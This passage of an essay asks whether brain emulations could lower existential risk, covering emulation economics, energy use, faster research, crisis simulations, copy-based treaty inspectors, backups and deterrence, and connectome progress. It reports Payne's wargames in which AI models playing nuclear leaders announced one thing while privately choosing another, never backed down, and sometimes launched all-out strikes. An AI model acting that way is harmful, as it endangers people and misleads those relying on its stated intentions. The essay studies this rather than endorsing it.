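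As an invented example, suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and one uploaded lawyer would accept living on $8,000, including her computing costs and loan payments. Each new copy of her adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage a little, but another copy is worth making as long as the wage is above $8,000. If other lawyers refused to copy themselves, her copies would do more of the work. Hanson concludes that a few uploads willing to copy themselves in each trade are enough to drive its wage down to near the lowest that any of them will accept.

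That minimum would tend to fall. Lenders would look for hard-working people who value even a poor life, since their copies could repay loans at lower wages. Those people and their copies would eventually make up most of the population. The population would stop growing when no capable upload wanted another copy at the going wage, or when a copy could no longer pay for its own power and hardware. Hanson thinks selection would push the population towards the second limit.

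More efficient computers would then do little for the climate. If engineers halve the power a mind needs, a copy can survive on a lower wage and the same power station can run twice as many people, so the population would grow and use much of the power saved.

Growing demand has offset efficiency gains in computing before. Sandberg noted in the collection of posts that includes *Energetics of the brain and AI* that the world's computing capacity had been growing by 58 per cent a year while the energy per calculation halved about every 19 months. These trends nearly cancelled out, so computing's total energy use barely changed. With AI, demand has grown faster than efficiency. Up to early 2025, the leading AI supercomputers delivered about a third more computing per watt each year, but their power use still doubled annually. Kolasi's *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*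 cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could use 1,500 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about as much electricity as India uses now. Sandberg's own guess, in the same posts, is that intelligence will always expand into whatever niche it finds and "use the available resources as intensively as possible", which is hard to reconcile with his image of a quiet forest under the desert.

Digital people might also be less eager to save nature because they could survive without it, as Hanson says in his talk *The Age of Em*. He expects biological people to live off investments in an economy that might double every month. Those who owned enough would become very rich, and rich people usually consume more.

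### Clean power, slower minds and limits on copies

A population explosion of digital people would emit little carbon dioxide if it ran entirely on solar or nuclear power. Ulrich suggests that digital people could use solar arrays and mine asteroids instead of damaging the Earth. But they would have to build panels and reactors as fast as they made new copies of themselves, and if coal or gas plants were quicker to build, the first copies would probably run on those.

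A large enough population of digital people would also warm the planet directly, because computers turn all their electricity into heat. According to The Roots of Progress, a blog on technology and industry, roughly 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, and about 300 of those currently stay and warm it. If digital people released another 300 terawatts from nuclear reactors, they would eventually raise the average temperature by nearly half a degree. At one kilowatt each, this would take 300 billion people. If their energy use doubled every month along with Hanson's economy, it would grow from 1 terawatt to 300 in a little over eight months. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway.

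Sandberg suggests that digital people could save energy by running slowly. Someone who needs 250 kilowatts at human speed could live at a hundredth of that speed on about 2.5 kilowatts, but would experience only a hundredth as much in a year. Hanson expects many retired people to accept this. Workers, however, would face pressure to run faster. His best guess is that a typical working emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a human, so one that needs a kilowatt at human speed would need a megawatt.

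The remaining reply is to limit the number of copies. After his talk, someone asked Hanson whether solar energy could make everybody in his imagined world wealthy. He said it could if there were very strong population control, but that this would have to be global and "really quite intrusive", since anyone with enough hardware could make more people. In the 1994 article he recommends taxing copies instead of banning them, and warns that a ban in one country would only drive the copying abroad or into hiding.

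Large populations of digital people would be harder to hide than Hanson's warning implies. A million of them running in secret at one kilowatt each would use a gigawatt of power and give it off as heat, which a satellite could detect. Governments might therefore be able to control copying through the electricity supply, without searching every computer. But governments that could together ration electricity worldwide could also cap carbon emissions, which would slow climate change whether or not anyone had been uploaded.

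### Warming before 2100

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the timing of any cut in emissions matters. Sandberg's forecasting model gave even odds of brain emulation by 2059, if it is possible at all, according to Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. If the world kept emitting about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year until then, those emissions would add roughly another 0.6 degrees of warming, which uploading people afterwards would not reverse.

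Generous assumptions give an upper limit on how much warming uploading could prevent this century. Suppose that emulation arrives in 2060, that digital people emit nothing, and that they replace a further 1 per cent of today's biological consumption each year, so that emissions in 2100 are 40 per cent lower than they would have been. If emissions would otherwise have stayed at their present rate, this would avoid about 340 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and about 0.15°C of warming. If other measures had already halved emissions by 2060, it would avoid less than 0.08°C.

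## Whether digital people would prevent wars or speed up solutions

Besides replacing biological consumers, digital people might prevent a catastrophe by developing vaccines and clean technologies faster, using simulations to find out which policies avert wars, or making treaties easier to enforce.

### A hundred thousand copies of one vaccine researcher

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky imagines a machine that makes instant copies of people. He observes that much of the economy revolves around a few people with scarce skills. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could pursue all the ideas she has no time for, and some could retrain as physicists or computer scientists.

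Copying would also produce the wealth and ideas needed for more copying. In Karnofsky's worked example, 100 people each produce one unit of goods a year, every ten units pay for one new copy, and the group's ideas raise productivity by 5 per cent. In the second year, 110 people produce 115.5 units, which pay for still more copies. Economic growth once accelerated in a similar way because richer societies had more children. This stopped when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, but copying could restart it. Karnofsky thinks an economy that now doubles every few decades might then double every year or month. He adds in a footnote that if ideas get harder to find, progress speeds up only while the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

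Suppose a dangerous new virus appears, and a government runs 100,000 copies of one vaccine researcher at ten times human speed. In a year, they would do a million years of thinking. Running them on the best 2026 chips would take 2.5 gigawatts if a mind needs 10^16 operations per second, and 250 gigawatts if it needs 10^18. The copies would all start with the same training and blind spots, so many would have the same ideas until their work made them different.

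For covid-19, thinking was not the slow part. In January 2020 scientists at Moderna and the US government settled on a vaccine design within days of seeing the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. In the final trial, about 30,000 volunteers had two injections four weeks apart, and the researchers then had to wait until enough of them caught the virus to compare the vaccine with a placebo. A faster researcher can't make a volunteer's immune system respond sooner. Roughly,

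total time = thinking time ÷ speed + waiting time

If developing a vaccine normally takes three years of thinking and seven years of waiting, researchers who think ten times faster would need 7.3 years in total, and infinitely fast researchers would still need seven.

Drug companies that use AI have met the same limit. Perrigo (2026), in *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*, calls clinical trials the real bottleneck. A pharmacologist quoted by Fortune (2025) says that drug development takes ten years and is deliberately slow, to make sure that drugs are safe and effective. The British company GSK hopes that AI and other digital tools will speed up its trials by 15 per cent, according to Aaj News' *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions*. In an emergency, regulators and companies can overlap steps that they normally take in sequence, but even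 the target for emergency vaccines is a long time in a fast pandemic. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, aims to have a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, according to Citeline's *How AI Can Help Reduce Vaccine R&D*.

Digital researchers might help more by choosing better drug and vaccine candidates than by thinking faster. The health-data company IQVIA (2026) found that AI had not yet made drug development faster overall but had raised success rates among smaller companies. Suppose each attempt at a vaccine takes five years and one in five succeeds. Researchers who try one candidate at a time would need 25 years on average to find one that works, or ten if better choices raised the success rate to one in two. They could also test many candidates at once, but bringing a new vaccine to the American market costs an average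 of $886.8 million, according to CIDRAP's *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development*.

Simulated patients might shorten the trials themselves. In challenge trials, doctors deliberately infect volunteers. These trials have helped against influenza and malaria, but many people object to them, so Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, suggests infecting simulated patients who feel nothing. He cites a case in which computer models predicted heart damage from drugs better than animal tests did. However, a simulated patient needs an immune system, and whole brain emulation copies only the brain. Biologists would have to model the rest of the body separately and check it against real patients.

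The case for faster research is weakest at the step from a good idea to its use in the world. Karnofsky considers the lack of a body a minor handicap for digital people, because robots could mine metal and build computers. That may be enough for the explosive economic growth he argues for, but even a working vaccine still needs factories to fill billions of vials, governments to decide who gets them first, and people to agree to the injection.

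### Problems whose answers a computer can check

Mathematics has almost no such step, and a result from September 2026 shows how fast many copies can work there. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether speeds in a smooth flow obeying them could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls it by far the most important proof an AI had yet found.

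About 10,000 AI agents, all running on the same unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours. Another AI model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's staff encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches, then used an AI tool to collect the best ideas and pass them between groups. Karnofsky had imagined digital people working in a similar way, with hundreds of temporary copies trying different approaches to a problem. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If all 10,000 worked for the full 88 hours, each averaged about 30 words a second, more than ten times as fast as people talk.

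The proof could spread quickly because anyone can run the check without trusting OpenAI, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. They also don't need to understand the argument, which mathematicians were still struggling to follow two weeks after the announcement, according to Landymore (2026) in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...*. The agents were not digital people, so much of this extra research may come before anyone emulates a brain.

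The result has changed little for engineers who work with real fluids. In Kovac's *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, the head of an engineering company says that a new aeroplane can take ten years and $30 billion to develop, and that physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests account for roughly half of the time and money. If so, infinitely fast designers would save at most about five years. But he says the tests are needed because simulation software is poor. Digital researchers who wrote better software might therefore shorten the testing as well as the design work, a possibility that the simple formula for the vaccine leaves out.

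Preventing a war is less of a purely intellectual problem than designing an aeroplane. Diplomats already know many ways to make nuclear war less likely, such as keeping fewer missiles ready to launch, but they usually lack agreement. Karnofsky hopes that digital people would improve social science, because they could run experiments on copies of themselves. For instance, a president could have several temporary copies hear the same intelligence from different advisers, and see whether they reached different decisions. This might expose a dangerous bias, but only if the president wanted to find it.

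Faster research also produces weapons faster. Saad describes a company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, that normally uses an AI model to find useful molecules while avoiding toxic ones. While preparing for a conference, its researchers set the model to favor toxicity instead. Within six hours, it had listed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be more toxic than a threshold based on one of the deadliest known chemical weapons. Some were existing weapons, and others belonged to an unexplored class. The company saw no serious obstacle to making them, and its researchers admitted that they had hardly thought about misuse in decades of work.

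The delays that hold up a vaccine would hold up a weapon less, although Saad does not draw this conclusion. A terrorist doesn't need to run safety trials, get a regulator's approval or manufacture a billion doses. If digital people speed up only the thinking, attackers may gain more than defenders. Defenders could partly offset this advantage by building trial sites and factories before they need them, and by restricting who can run the most dangerous research.

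### Rehearsing catastrophes in simulation

Digital people might also be research subjects. Saad, a philosopher, considers simulating whole societies of at least tens of thousands of interacting minds. Researchers could simulate the twenty-first century many times and count how often nuclear war breaks out. They could then add a hotline or remove a class of missile, repeat the simulations, and see whether wars became rarer. Saad suggests using the same method to see how often climate disasters lead to wars, to find flaws in proposed safety measures, and to "peek ahead" at inventions that would destroy any civilisation that made them.

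Simulation already informs debate about nuclear war. Saad cites a 2022 study that simulated how a large war between the United States and Russia would affect the world's food supply and estimated that five billion people would die. Scientists can partly check that study's models of smoke, weather and crops against volcanic eruptions and past harvests. Estimating how often such wars would start requires a model of leaders' decisions, and two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war that scientists could check it against.

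Running more simulations would not solve this problem. If 300 of 10,000 simulated centuries end in nuclear war, the estimated risk is 3 per cent, with a random error of no more than about a third of a percentage point. But if the simulated leaders are twice as ready to launch as real ones, the true figure may be nearer 1.5 per cent, and another million runs would reduce the random error without correcting that bias.

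*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) shows how much the players matter. Three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and notified only the player whose action had been replaced. No model gave way or withdrew, even under heavy pressure, and a few launched all-out nuclear attacks.

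Small changes in the set-up reversed the results. Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. Payne also reports earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which AI models were significantly more aggressive than human security experts in the same imagined crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne's games were all in English and asks whether cultural associations in other languages could make models more restrained. All three models are now old, but the question of whether models act like human leaders would apply to newer ones too. Payne concludes that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

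Emulations of real politicians and generals should be better stand-ins than AI models, since they would start with human memories and fears. But an emulated general who knew the war was simulated might take more risks than in a real one, and hiding this from the general would be a cruel deception. Saad warns that research simulations full of conscious, suffering minds could themselves be catastrophes. Suppose researchers run 1,000 simulated societies of 50,000 conscious people each. If a tenth of the societies have a nuclear war that kills half their inhabitants, the experiment kills 2.5 million people. Researchers could avoid this by simulating people who feel nothing, if such people could still imitate the decisions of people with feelings. Saad gives a roughly 60 per cent chance that large simulations with conscious inhabitants will become feasible, provided technology keeps advancing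 for another century.

By then, superintelligent AI might have made such simulations unnecessary. Saad replies that even a superintelligent system would have limited computing power and could not predict a whole society from the laws of physics, so it might use simulations too.

The greatest danger in using simulations is that a government will believe a wrong result, or use a correct one to win a war. In one of Saad's imagined futures, a regional power in 2125 concludes from wargames and economic models that it is losing its advantage and that its neighbours will attack within ten years. It strikes first, other countries join in, and the war becomes nuclear and worldwide, without anyone finding out whether the neighbours would have attacked.

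### Groups of copies as treaty inspectors

Governments often know which agreement would make them all safer but can't trust one another to keep it. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that copying emulations might help. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

Competition would favour such groups because they could copy and delete their members freely. Suppose an emulated programmer works best in the first hour after a good night's sleep. Her group could save her state then, start a copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, test them, and keep only the best. Members of a superorganism would accept deletion, whereas workers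 who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

Some people might accept such a life. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might fear deletion but accept it for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Employers and investors would need only a few such people, since they could copy them. If wages had already fallen close to the cost of hardware, as Hanson predicts, a group with even slightly more productive workers could underbid its rivals until they could no longer pay for the hardware they run on. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* suggests a similar process among biological clones, in which families with strong solidarity and patience would outgrow families of short-sighted individualists.

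A country could forbid all this, but its rivals might not. If two economies started equal, and one doubled every month while the other doubled every two months, the first would be 64 times as large as the second after a year. Shulman expects the slower country either to drop its rules or to lose its independence.

The same willingness to be deleted could make treaties enforceable. A country that lets in foreign weapons inspectors usually fears that they will also learn what to target. Under Shulman's plan, each side would contribute copies to a joint inspection team, which would run inside a program whose code everyone could read. All members would see the same camera feeds and records, and each could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public, so that nobody could hide a code in them. Afterwards the team would go back to an earlier saved state and forget everything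 except what it had reported, so inspectors could search a missile base thoroughly without taking home details of its layout.

Such inspections could reduce the risk of war by letting each country know whether its rival was secretly building weapons. But each would have to be sure that the computer in the other's base was running the agreed program, that nobody had secretly copied the inspectors before their reset, and that the cameras showed the real base. Shulman's open-source program would help countries check which program was running, but engineers would still have to trust the computer's chips. Inspectors, human or digital, can also miss a factory they don't know about.

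Within a country, copies of one trusted person could staff the whole army, police and civil service. Shulman imagines one such official for every other resident, though he doesn't calculate the cost. These officials could stop anyone from building a weapon of mass destruction, and could protect a liberal constitution or enforce a permanent dictatorship equally well. The government would replace them with fresh copies before they could change their minds, so it would not have to worry about a guard refusing to shoot.

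Competition between superorganisms could override human values even without a dictator. If small gains in productivity decided which groups survived, groups would have to try risky changes to their members' minds, even changes that might make the members insane or alter what they cared about. Over time the population might lose traits such as happiness and humour, and earlier humans and emulations would have thought the result worthless. Shulman sees this as a reason for superorganisms to unite under one world authority, which could stop this competition, but admits that a united world could also have terrible values. He recommends choosing and testing the first emulations with great care, because their descendants might decide which values last.

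### Hanson's reply

Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, disputes that groups of copies would grow nearly that large. He points out that evolution and business both reward cooperation, yet loyalty and shared values are strong in a body or a small team and much weaker in a species or a nation. He argues that if sharing values on a large scale were easy, it would already be common. The parts of a large system have to adapt to different circumstances, and finding and removing the resulting differences in values could take a lot of effort. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly, for example because they have different information.

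Deleting every copy after a short time would also hold back innovation. Suppose a group needs lawyers, welders and doctors, and lets one member of each trade learn from years of experience. The group may be unable to merge the three minds into one that has all their skills. If it instead keeps a single master copy, it must choose whoever is best on average, and she may be worse at each job than the specialist.

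Hanson also thinks that contracts and property rights would provide most of the benefits. Before copying herself, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. People who accepted those terms peacefully would do well without needing to be devoted to a superorganism. He grants that copies trained for one trade would find it somewhat easier to cooperate. He concludes that organisations might become a bit larger than today's, not that one would take over the world.

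His objection is strong against a world run by one superorganism, and it makes both the permanent dictatorship and the world authority seem less likely. It is weaker against the inspection teams, which would be small and share one limited task, and whose members would not need to be willing to die. An ordinary digital person might agree by contract to forget a month's work for good pay. This is an inference from the two arguments combined, but if it is right, governments could have Shulman's inspectors without his superorganisms. They would still have to find a way to trust the machines.

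### Whether leaders with backups would risk nuclear war

Shulman gives one direct argument that copying could make war more likely. Suppose two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely but lose 90 per cent of its own people to retaliation. Attackers who care about their individual survival have a very good reason not to strike, because each faces a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, the loss would be no worse than everyday deletion, because it could build new hardware from the spoils and replace its members.

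The same reasoning applies in a weaker form to an ordinary leader with a recent backup. Let V be what a leader expects to gain by destroying the enemy, r the chance of retaliation, and H the harm that retaliation would do to whatever the leader cares about. A leader who simply weighs these against each other will hold back as long as

r × H > V

Suppose V is 10, r is 0.9 and H is 100. The expected harm, r × H, is 90, which is more than V, so the leader is deterred. If backups reduce H to 10, the expected harm falls to 9, which is less than V, and an attack looks worthwhile.

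Shulman does not discuss what happens when both sides have backups, but Cold War strategy is a guide. Many strategists thought that missile submarines made war less likely, because an enemy could not destroy them in a surprise attack. Many of them also thought that defences for cities made war more likely, because a government that could protect its people might be less afraid to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences partly for this reason.

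Like city defences, backups would reduce H. They might also reduce V, because an enemy whose leaders, engineers and officers could return from storage would not stay defeated. If V fell from 10 to 2 in the example, an expected harm of 9 would again be enough to deter an attack. But V would fall only if the enemy could rebuild, and backups of people would not replace its factories or missiles. The most dangerous case is therefore one in which backups make leaders feel safe but could not restore a defeated country.

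Backups might also give leaders more time. An American president told of incoming missiles has perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to fire back before they land. In 1983 sunlight on clouds triggered a Soviet warning of American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm. A president whose copy could take over elsewhere, with weapons that would survive the attack, could wait to see whether the missiles were real, which would make an accidental war less likely. However, submarines and a line of succession already provide much of the same assurance, and presidents still plan for a decision within minutes.

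An enemy would try to destroy the backups as well. Before a war, its hackers might hide a flaw in the other side's archive, and anyone who found it would have good reason to expect an attack. Archives in neutral countries would become targets, so if Bahrain's government kept its files in Frankfurt, a war in the Gulf could reach Germany.

A leader who was certain to survive would still have much to lose. Retaliation could destroy the leader's power, country and friends, and most of the population might still be biological and have no backups. But political leaders have often sent other people to their deaths while safe themselves, and leaders with backups might find it easier to believe that the dead would return.

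Payne's games provide only a hint of how digital people would behave in a crisis. The AI models had no lives to lose, and they readily used nuclear weapons. But they also had no citizens or real enemies, and may have treated the crisis as a game to win. Payne also found that fighting escalated faster when both sides' threats were believable, which suggests that stronger deterrence doesn't always make opponents more cautious.

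Backups can lower existential risk even if they make war more likely, provided the chance of war doesn't rise too much. Take again the invented 20 per cent chance of war and 5 per cent chance of no recovery, which give an existential risk of 1 per cent. Suppose backups halve the chance of no recovery to 2.5 per cent. If leaders then take more risks and the chance of war rises to 30 per cent, existential risk falls to 0.75 per cent, but a war that could kill billions becomes 50 per cent more likely. If the chance of war rises to 40 per cent, existential risk returns to 1 per cent and the expected number of deaths from war doubles.

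## Whether emulations could arrive in time

Backups cannot help anyone in a war that happens before brain emulation exists. The argument's third premise is that digital people arrive before the catastrophe, so it matters how far the technology has come and how much danger faster development could avert.

### Which brains scientists have mapped

An emulation starts from a connectome, a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them. Biologists published the first one in 1986, for the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The work took 15 years and combined slices from several worms, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

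The next adult animal to be mapped was the fruit fly. In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the brain of a female, with 139,255 neurons. Two teams have since added the nerve cord, which, like a spinal cord, carries commands to the legs and wings. A team led from Harvard and Princeton published its map in June 2026, according to Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026). In September, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) described the 166,691 neurons of a male. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the male map the largest brain map to date. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI tracing most of the cells, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

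Nobody has mapped the whole brain of a mammal. The largest finished map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The largest human map also covers about a cubic millimetre, which is 0.00007 per cent of the brain. By 2025, researchers had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in it.

Between 1986 and 2024, the largest map of an adult brain grew from about 300 neurons to 139,255, doubling on average every 4.3 years. Mapping a human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would take 19 more doublings, or until about 2107 at that rate. But most of the growth was recent. If we start from a partial fly map of 22,000 neurons in 2020, the doubling time is about two years, and a complete human map would arrive around 2065. These extrapolations are crude, and either date could be badly wrong. A complete map would also be only the first step toward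 an emulation.

### Whether anyone has emulated a fly

In March 2026 a San Francisco start-up, Eon Systems, announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). Eon said it had "uploaded" a fly. In its video, the fly walks towards a slice of banana, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and eats.

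Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It explains that the team combined brain and body models that other researchers had already published. The main brain model came from Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses in the FlyWire map multiplied by one constant for the whole brain, and its sign is positive if the first neuron excites the second and negative if it inhibits it. Shiu's team chose the constant so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would strongly activate a neuron that extends its mouthparts.

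Zanichelli and colleagues report that, even with only that one number to adjust, the model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. (Shiu co-wrote the report and also worked on Eon's fly.) But the simulated neurons all have the same electrical properties and never fire unless something stimulates them. The model also leaves out most of the chemical signals that change a fly's behaviour when it is hungry or ready to mate.

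The brain model also controlled much less of the virtual body than the video suggests. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord, and Eon used a handful of them to control speed, steering, grooming and feeding. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turned those signals into leg movements. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each signal affected the body. Eon admits that the fly's simulated vision was somewhat "decorative", because it had little effect on what the fly did. Learning was largely missing. An emulation has to follow the same rule from one moment to the next as the brain it copies, and Eon's fly doesn't do that.

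Two weeks later, researchers at the University of Washington showed that getting a virtual fly to walk is poor evidence that a model has captured a fly's brain. In *The digital sphinx*, they put the wiring of a *C. elegans* worm, which has no legs, in control of a virtual fly's body, then trained artificial neural networks to translate between the two until the fly walked. The paper's reviewers accepted the warning but wanted a further check. One proposed replacing the worm's wiring with random connections to find out whether it had contributed anything. Another pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so their circuits might have helped to produce the walking rhythm.

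The male fly's connectome prompted another wave of claims in September, when hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examines how these worked and reports that the Beat Saber fly had been trained on a single song, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw. He concludes that "we have not uploaded flies" and that getting a full loop from sensation to movement is still a research problem.

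In more careful work now under way, a team at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia has linked a map of the nerve cord to each of a virtual fly's 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles, according to a Chinese news report (许 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*). When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to turn, its steering neurons became active in patterns like those in living flies. This is better evidence than a lifelike walk because it compares activity inside the model with activity inside the animal. Still, by late 2026 nobody had emulated any animal's whole brain, not even that of the worm whose wiring has been known for 40 years.

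### What a human brain still requires

Scanning is the most predictable part of the work. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping a neuron at about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the first worm mapped. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The FlyWire team spent 33 person-years checking its map of a fly brain. At the same effort per neuron, checking a human brain would take about 20 million person-years, and human neurons are larger and more intricate than a fly's. However, the latest AI tracing methods make at most a tenth as many errors of some important kinds, and each such improvement saves a great deal of checking. The raw images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, though the best compression might reduce this to around 20 million.

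Progress in modelling is harder to predict, because a connectome shows which neurons connect but not how they behave. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers stimulated individual neurons in living worms and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they are not connected to.

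One remedy would be to record a brain at work before scanning it, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each one fire. In mice, the most anyone has recorded is about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain, and physical limits may prevent anyone from recording a whole mammal's brain this way. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest studying worms, fish and flies until researchers can work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, and then applying what they learn to mammals. Researchers do not know whether this will work for human neurons.

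Computers may already be powerful enough to emulate a human brain, if simple models of neurons are sufficient. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take between 2.6 × 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 operations per second. They would also need the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the leading AI chips of 2025, and the largest AI data centres have many more. Human neurons probably need more memory than mouse neurons because they have more synapses, and moving data between so many chips would slow the emulation down.

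Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money could plausibly bring it forward by years.

### What experts expected in 2025

Two surveys from 2025 are relevant to when emulation might arrive, though neither asked for a date. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 AI specialists and 7 professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds that could benefit or be harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. The table gives the median answers.

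| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone creates one by 2030 | 20% |
| By 2040 | 40% |
| By 2050 | 50% |
| By 2100 | 65% |
| Someone creates one eventually | 73% |

These dates are mostly about AI. When Caviola and Saad asked what the first digital mind would be, the median answers were 50 per cent for a machine-learning system, 15 per cent for a brain simulation, 10 per cent for something else and 20 per cent for no digital mind ever. Yet the same respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of experience in principle, at 88 per cent compared with 70 per cent for machine learning. They expected machine learning to come first because companies are investing heavily in it, while large brain-simulation projects have a record of missing their goals.

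The survey gives much less reason to expect emulations than to expect digital minds in general. Respondents gave brain simulations about a fifth of the probability they assigned to the three kinds of digital mind. If that share were the same at every date, there would be roughly a 10 per cent chance that the first digital mind was a brain simulation and arrived by 2050, and a 13 per cent chance by 2100. The 2050 figure should probably be lower, since several respondents expected emulation only in the distant future. Emulations could also arrive after another kind of digital mind, which the question didn't cover.

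Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously. Their respondents also often mentioned that a catastrophe might come first, and some had already lowered their estimates for this reason. Subtracting the chance of a catastrophe from the 65 per cent estimate for 2100 would therefore be double counting.

The other survey covered people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people after death in the hope of reviving them. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 people between April and June, and 22 responded. They asked respondents how likely it was that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025, assuming that civilisation and the preserved brains survived and that technology had advanced as far as necessary. The mean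 answer was 62 per cent (the paper gives no median), compared with 53 per cent for rebuilding the body molecule by molecule and 23 per cent for repairing its cells. Fourteen of the 22 expected emulation to be the first of these methods to become available.

This is encouraging for people who hope to be revived someday, but it has almost no bearing on the third premise. A technology that arrives in 2500 would count as a success in the survey, and the results assume that no catastrophe happens first. The respondents also had professional reasons to be optimistic.

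### If advanced AI comes first

Both surveys predate the AI progress of 2026, including the Navier–Stokes proof. Such progress makes early digital minds more likely if machine-learning systems can be conscious, but proving a theorem does not show that they can be. This progress also makes AI able to do nearly all human work more likely to arrive before emulation. In 2025 the median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey already gave only a 27.5 per cent chance that any digital mind would come before such AI.

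AI could also speed up the development of emulations. It already traces neurons, and better systems could design microscopes and fit models to recordings. But as with vaccines, the physical work would still take time, because someone would have to slice and image a brain and check the models against living animals.

For premise 3, the more important possibility is that advanced AI either makes a catastrophe such as nuclear war practically impossible or destroys humanity before emulations arrive. Suppose emulation would normally arrive in 2070, and a large research programme could bring it forward to 2050. If superintelligent AI has either effect in 2040, the programme would provide no protection against nuclear war. A 70 per cent chance of this would reduce the programme's expected benefit by 70 per cent. Fast AI progress can therefore weaken the case for speeding up emulation, even if it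 also brings emulation closer.

### State risk and transition risk

The case for hurrying rests on a distinction between state risks and transition risks that Bostrom drew in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk accumulates for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts. For example, living with nuclear arsenals for 40 years is about twice as dangerous as living with them for 20. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from passing through a change, much like crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

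If a new technology would end a state risk, every year of delay adds to the danger. The transition risk may be about the same whenever the technology arrives, and if so, sooner is better. This can be true even of a dangerous technology, if it is coming anyway and nobody would use the extra time to make it safer. If people would use that time well, hurrying would make the transition more dangerous.

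### How much extra danger would cancel the benefit

Let h be the yearly existential risk from some hazard, such as nuclear war, and let f be the share of it that emulations would remove. Before emulations arrive, humanity faces a risk of h each year, and afterwards (1 − f) × h. Bringing their arrival forward by D years replaces D years at the higher level with D years at the lower one, which saves

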